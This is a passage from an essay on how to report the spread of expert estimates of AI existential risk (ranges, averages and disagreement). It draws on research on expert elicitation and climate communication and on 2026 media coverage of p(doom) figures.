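Many readers may turn the range back into an average. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, reanalysed answers from people in 24 countries who had read sentences from climate reports containing words such as "likely". They gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors had in mind. About three quarters of the best estimates were within five percentage points of the midpoint between the other two. A reader who treats 0.12–20% in the same way will come away with about 10%, the very figure that the range was supposed to replace. (These people were choosing their own ranges, though, and someone who thinks in ratios might settle on 1.5% instead.)

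Other readers favour one end of the range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports a study in which people read that a chemical in drinking water had a one-in-a-million chance of causing cancer, but that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. About half thought the highest figure was correct. In a study of global warming forecasts, people who accepted climate change were more likely to consider the higher values in a range probable, while people who doubted it leaned towards the lower values. With a range of 0.12–20% for AI risk, people on both sides can likewise choose a number that fits what they already believe.

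Readers can also mistake a dispute for shared uncertainty. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showed 130 students pairs of expert forecasts of sea-level rise over 50 years. In one version, one expert said 10 inches and the other said 40. In another, both said 10 to 40 inches. The students rated the second pair more favourably, and their own estimates stayed closer to what the experts had said. A newspaper that reported "10 to 40 inches" in both cases would give readers the impression that the experts agreed on the range.

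Smithson notes that the difference between conflict and vagueness can seem unnecessary in theories that use sets of probabilities, but it is important for public reporting. The sceptics and the concerned experts each have a definite opinion, so "experts put the risk at 0.12–20%" misdescribes them if it sounds like a joint admission that nobody knows, though readers may fairly conclude that they themselves don't know. People seem to prefer vague experts who agree to precise experts who disagree, so an organisation that wants its panel to look credible has a motive to print the range and leave out the disagreement.

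### Fringe views and excuses for delay

Journalists who give a scientific consensus and its deniers equal time create what researchers call false balance, and a range can do the same by giving one extreme answer undue prominence. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) discusses the alternative of weighting each position by the evidence for it, for instance by inviting more defenders of the consensus than deniers. That works for vaccines, but nobody can yet say how much weight the evidence gives to a 1% or a 90% risk from AI, so a reporter can do little more than print how many people hold each view.

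Even the number of experts on each side is informative about the profession only if the organisers recruited people to represent it. In the 2014 talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan, an engineer who has run many expert elicitations, explains that they are meant to cover every major school of thought, not to sample a profession. The two-group panel has equal numbers on each side by design, so a range that omits those counts loses no information about the profession as a whole. The AI Impacts survey did try to sample a profession, so omitting its counts loses most of what it found. A range is therefore a reasonable summary of a small panel chosen for its disagreement, but a poor summary of a large survey.

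Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) mention communication experts' worry that telling the public about uncertainty in climate science encourages political inaction, but precise figures don't prevent inaction. Benjamin and Budescu describe a report that projected a sea-level rise of 39 inches in North Carolina by 2100, with a range of 15 to 55 inches. Local groups that feared for the economy campaigned against it, and the local government then banned policies based on such projections. Benjamin and Budescu blame the report for being too precise. Since it did include a range, the money at stake in coastal property probably explains more of the backlash than the format does.

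### The climate debate on combining experts

Climate researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether to combine expert opinions at all. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, treats difficulty in combining them as a warning that the analyst should try a different kind of analysis. Keith complained that too much climate research prepared tools for a benevolent world dictator who would weigh all the costs and benefits at once. Such a dictator would need a combined number for everything, but no one has that role in climate policy or in AI. An agency deciding whether to require audits needs to know whether auditors would find dangerous behaviour, which it can't learn from the average p(doom).

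Morgan generally prefers to display the range of expert opinion, and the 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation* discusses when combining judgments makes sense. If the experts have very different models of the science, a combined distribution may represent nobody's view. Morgan's charts show each expert's answer side by side, so they are a precedent for publishing individual estimates rather than just the lowest and the highest.

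Morgan objects most firmly to averaging experts' estimates before a calculation whose output isn't proportional to its input. As an invented example, suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another at 10% a year. Over 50 years, the first estimate gives a 95% chance of survival and the second gives 0.5%, for an average of 48%. An analyst who averages the yearly risks before calculating gets a 7.5% chance of survival. CCSP recommends working through the consequences of each expert's view separately. This avoids the error and shows whether the disagreement affects the decision, which it sometimes doesn't.

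A consensus process, like an average, can hide disagreement. Morgan suggests in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* that the IPCC's consensus judgements are often narrower than the range of opinions individual scientists express. Morgan advised questioning each member of an author team before the team meets. Organisers of reports on AI could easily do the same.

Clemen and Winkler (1999) point out, however, that analysts consult several experts to get as much information as possible, and a list of conflicting opinions leaves the reader to combine that information. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* defends a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, and cites its use in a 2013 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Researchers can write test questions with known answers about ice sheets, but the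 closest equivalent for AI is the forecasters' short-run record. That record had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so the case for combining opinions is weaker for AI.

But Morgan's first condition, that some people can predict the subject, is a problem for every format. Morgan doubts that anyone can when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave, and an AI catastrophe would depend heavily on what companies and governments do.

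### How people read the figures of September 2026

That doubt became a public argument in September 2026, after Hubinger wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". Others quickly repeated the number without its context. Tom's Hardware put the figure first in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and named the source afterwards. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, wrote that the people building AI "have already calculated the odds", although Hubinger had offered a personal opinion. Even a critic, Shendruk (2026), misreported the deadline in *Stop trusting the extinction math* as 2030, which was four years away rather than ten.

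Scribner (2026) did better in *Here's how AI could kill us all* by listing several people's estimates, warning that they mean different things by "doom" and saying that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. But every percentage on the list is 10% or higher. The one clear sceptic, Yann LeCun, said only that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A range built from the list would start at 10% because the person with the lowest estimate gave no number. The article also charts experts' estimates for catastrophic harm by 2030, which go as high as 21.5%. These apparently come from the Delphi study that counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a reader of an article about extinction could easily miss that definition.

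In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, whose title uses another researcher's phrase, Benthall (2026) asks what could be similarly bad. Benthall also objects that "AI" is too vague to name a hazard. Choosing a range over an average resolves neither objection, because the report has to define the event first.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what the forecasts are for. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to make better decisions. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered what kind of machine would supply it. The forecast may have been accurate, but the planners needed to know about laptops and games consoles. Likewise, a government that knew the risk of extinction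 was exactly 10% still wouldn't know what to guard against.

Harford is more interested in a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of different sizes. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The forecasts of smaller disasters are the useful ones, since we can check them and may learn something from them about the larger disasters. The link could be weak, though, since superforecasters have given higher probabilities than experts to small AI disasters but lower ones to extinction.

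### If the numbers have no basis

Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that forecasters of extinction have neither. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without attaching a number. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks that combining many hunches only produces another hunch. If Shendruk is right, the two ends of a range are also only hunches.

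This is a good objection to the statements "the risk is 10%" and "the risk is between 0.12% and 20%". It is weaker against "these experts' estimates run from 0.12% to 20%", which is a fact about the experts whether or not they have good grounds for their estimates. Headlines confuse claims about the risk with claims about the estimates. A report can distinguish them by grading the evidence separately, as medical reviewers do on a scale from "very low quality" to "high quality". Hinton did something similar when, according to Scribner, he gave an estimate and also called such estimates wild guesses.

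Words alone aren't a safe substitute for numbers. Morgan describes members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory board translating "likely" into numbers. The lowest probability they would call likely varied by four orders of magnitude between members, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". Gold writes that AI poses "serious risks". A sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned expert at 20% could both sign that sentence without revealing how far apart they are.

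Numbers also let people compare different uses of their time. Gowers argues that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. A reader can dispute the 0.1% more easily than the claim that "mathematicians could make a real difference".

### Disagreement about what counts as a reason

Two people may both arrive at 5%, one by comparing AI with earlier technologies and the other by reasoning about what a system with its own goals would do. A laboratory finding about AI goals might change only the second person's estimate. The first four of the five formats would show the two as agreeing.

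Probabilities can express some of this if the organisers ask for more of them. Morgan describes a study in which health experts estimated the cancer risk from formaldehyde partly by judging how likely each of several biological models was to be correct. For AI, the organisers could first ask how likely advanced systems are to have goals of their own. Suppose one sceptic gives that a 0.6% chance, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it happens, and another gives it a 60% chance, with a 0.2% risk. If neither sees any other danger, both put the overall risk of catastrophe at 0.12%. But if such systems appeared tomorrow, the first sceptic's estimate would rise to 20% and the second's only to 0.2%.

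A range works as long as everybody accepts the question. In Morgan's interviews, a junior colleague would sometimes tell an expert that an answer seemed to conflict with some research group's work. Usually the expert already knew, and discounted that group because of doubts about how it calibrated its instruments. A probability can show that the expert ignores the group's results, but not whether the doubts are justified. Gowers's layers of argument raise the same difficulty, because a histogram gives the same weight to an estimate that rests on an objection with a well-known answer as to one that deals with that answer.

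Some people, including Narayanan and Kapoor, refuse to use probabilities for human extinction from AI. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues question whether probabilities capture all of scientists' uncertainty even in climate research, where the models are far better. Recording a refusal as 0–100% would widen any range to the whole scale and make Narayanan and Kapoor look undecided, when they have firm opinions about AI. Leaving them out makes the remaining experts look like the whole field. A survey can instead state, next to its histogram, how many people declined to give a number and why.
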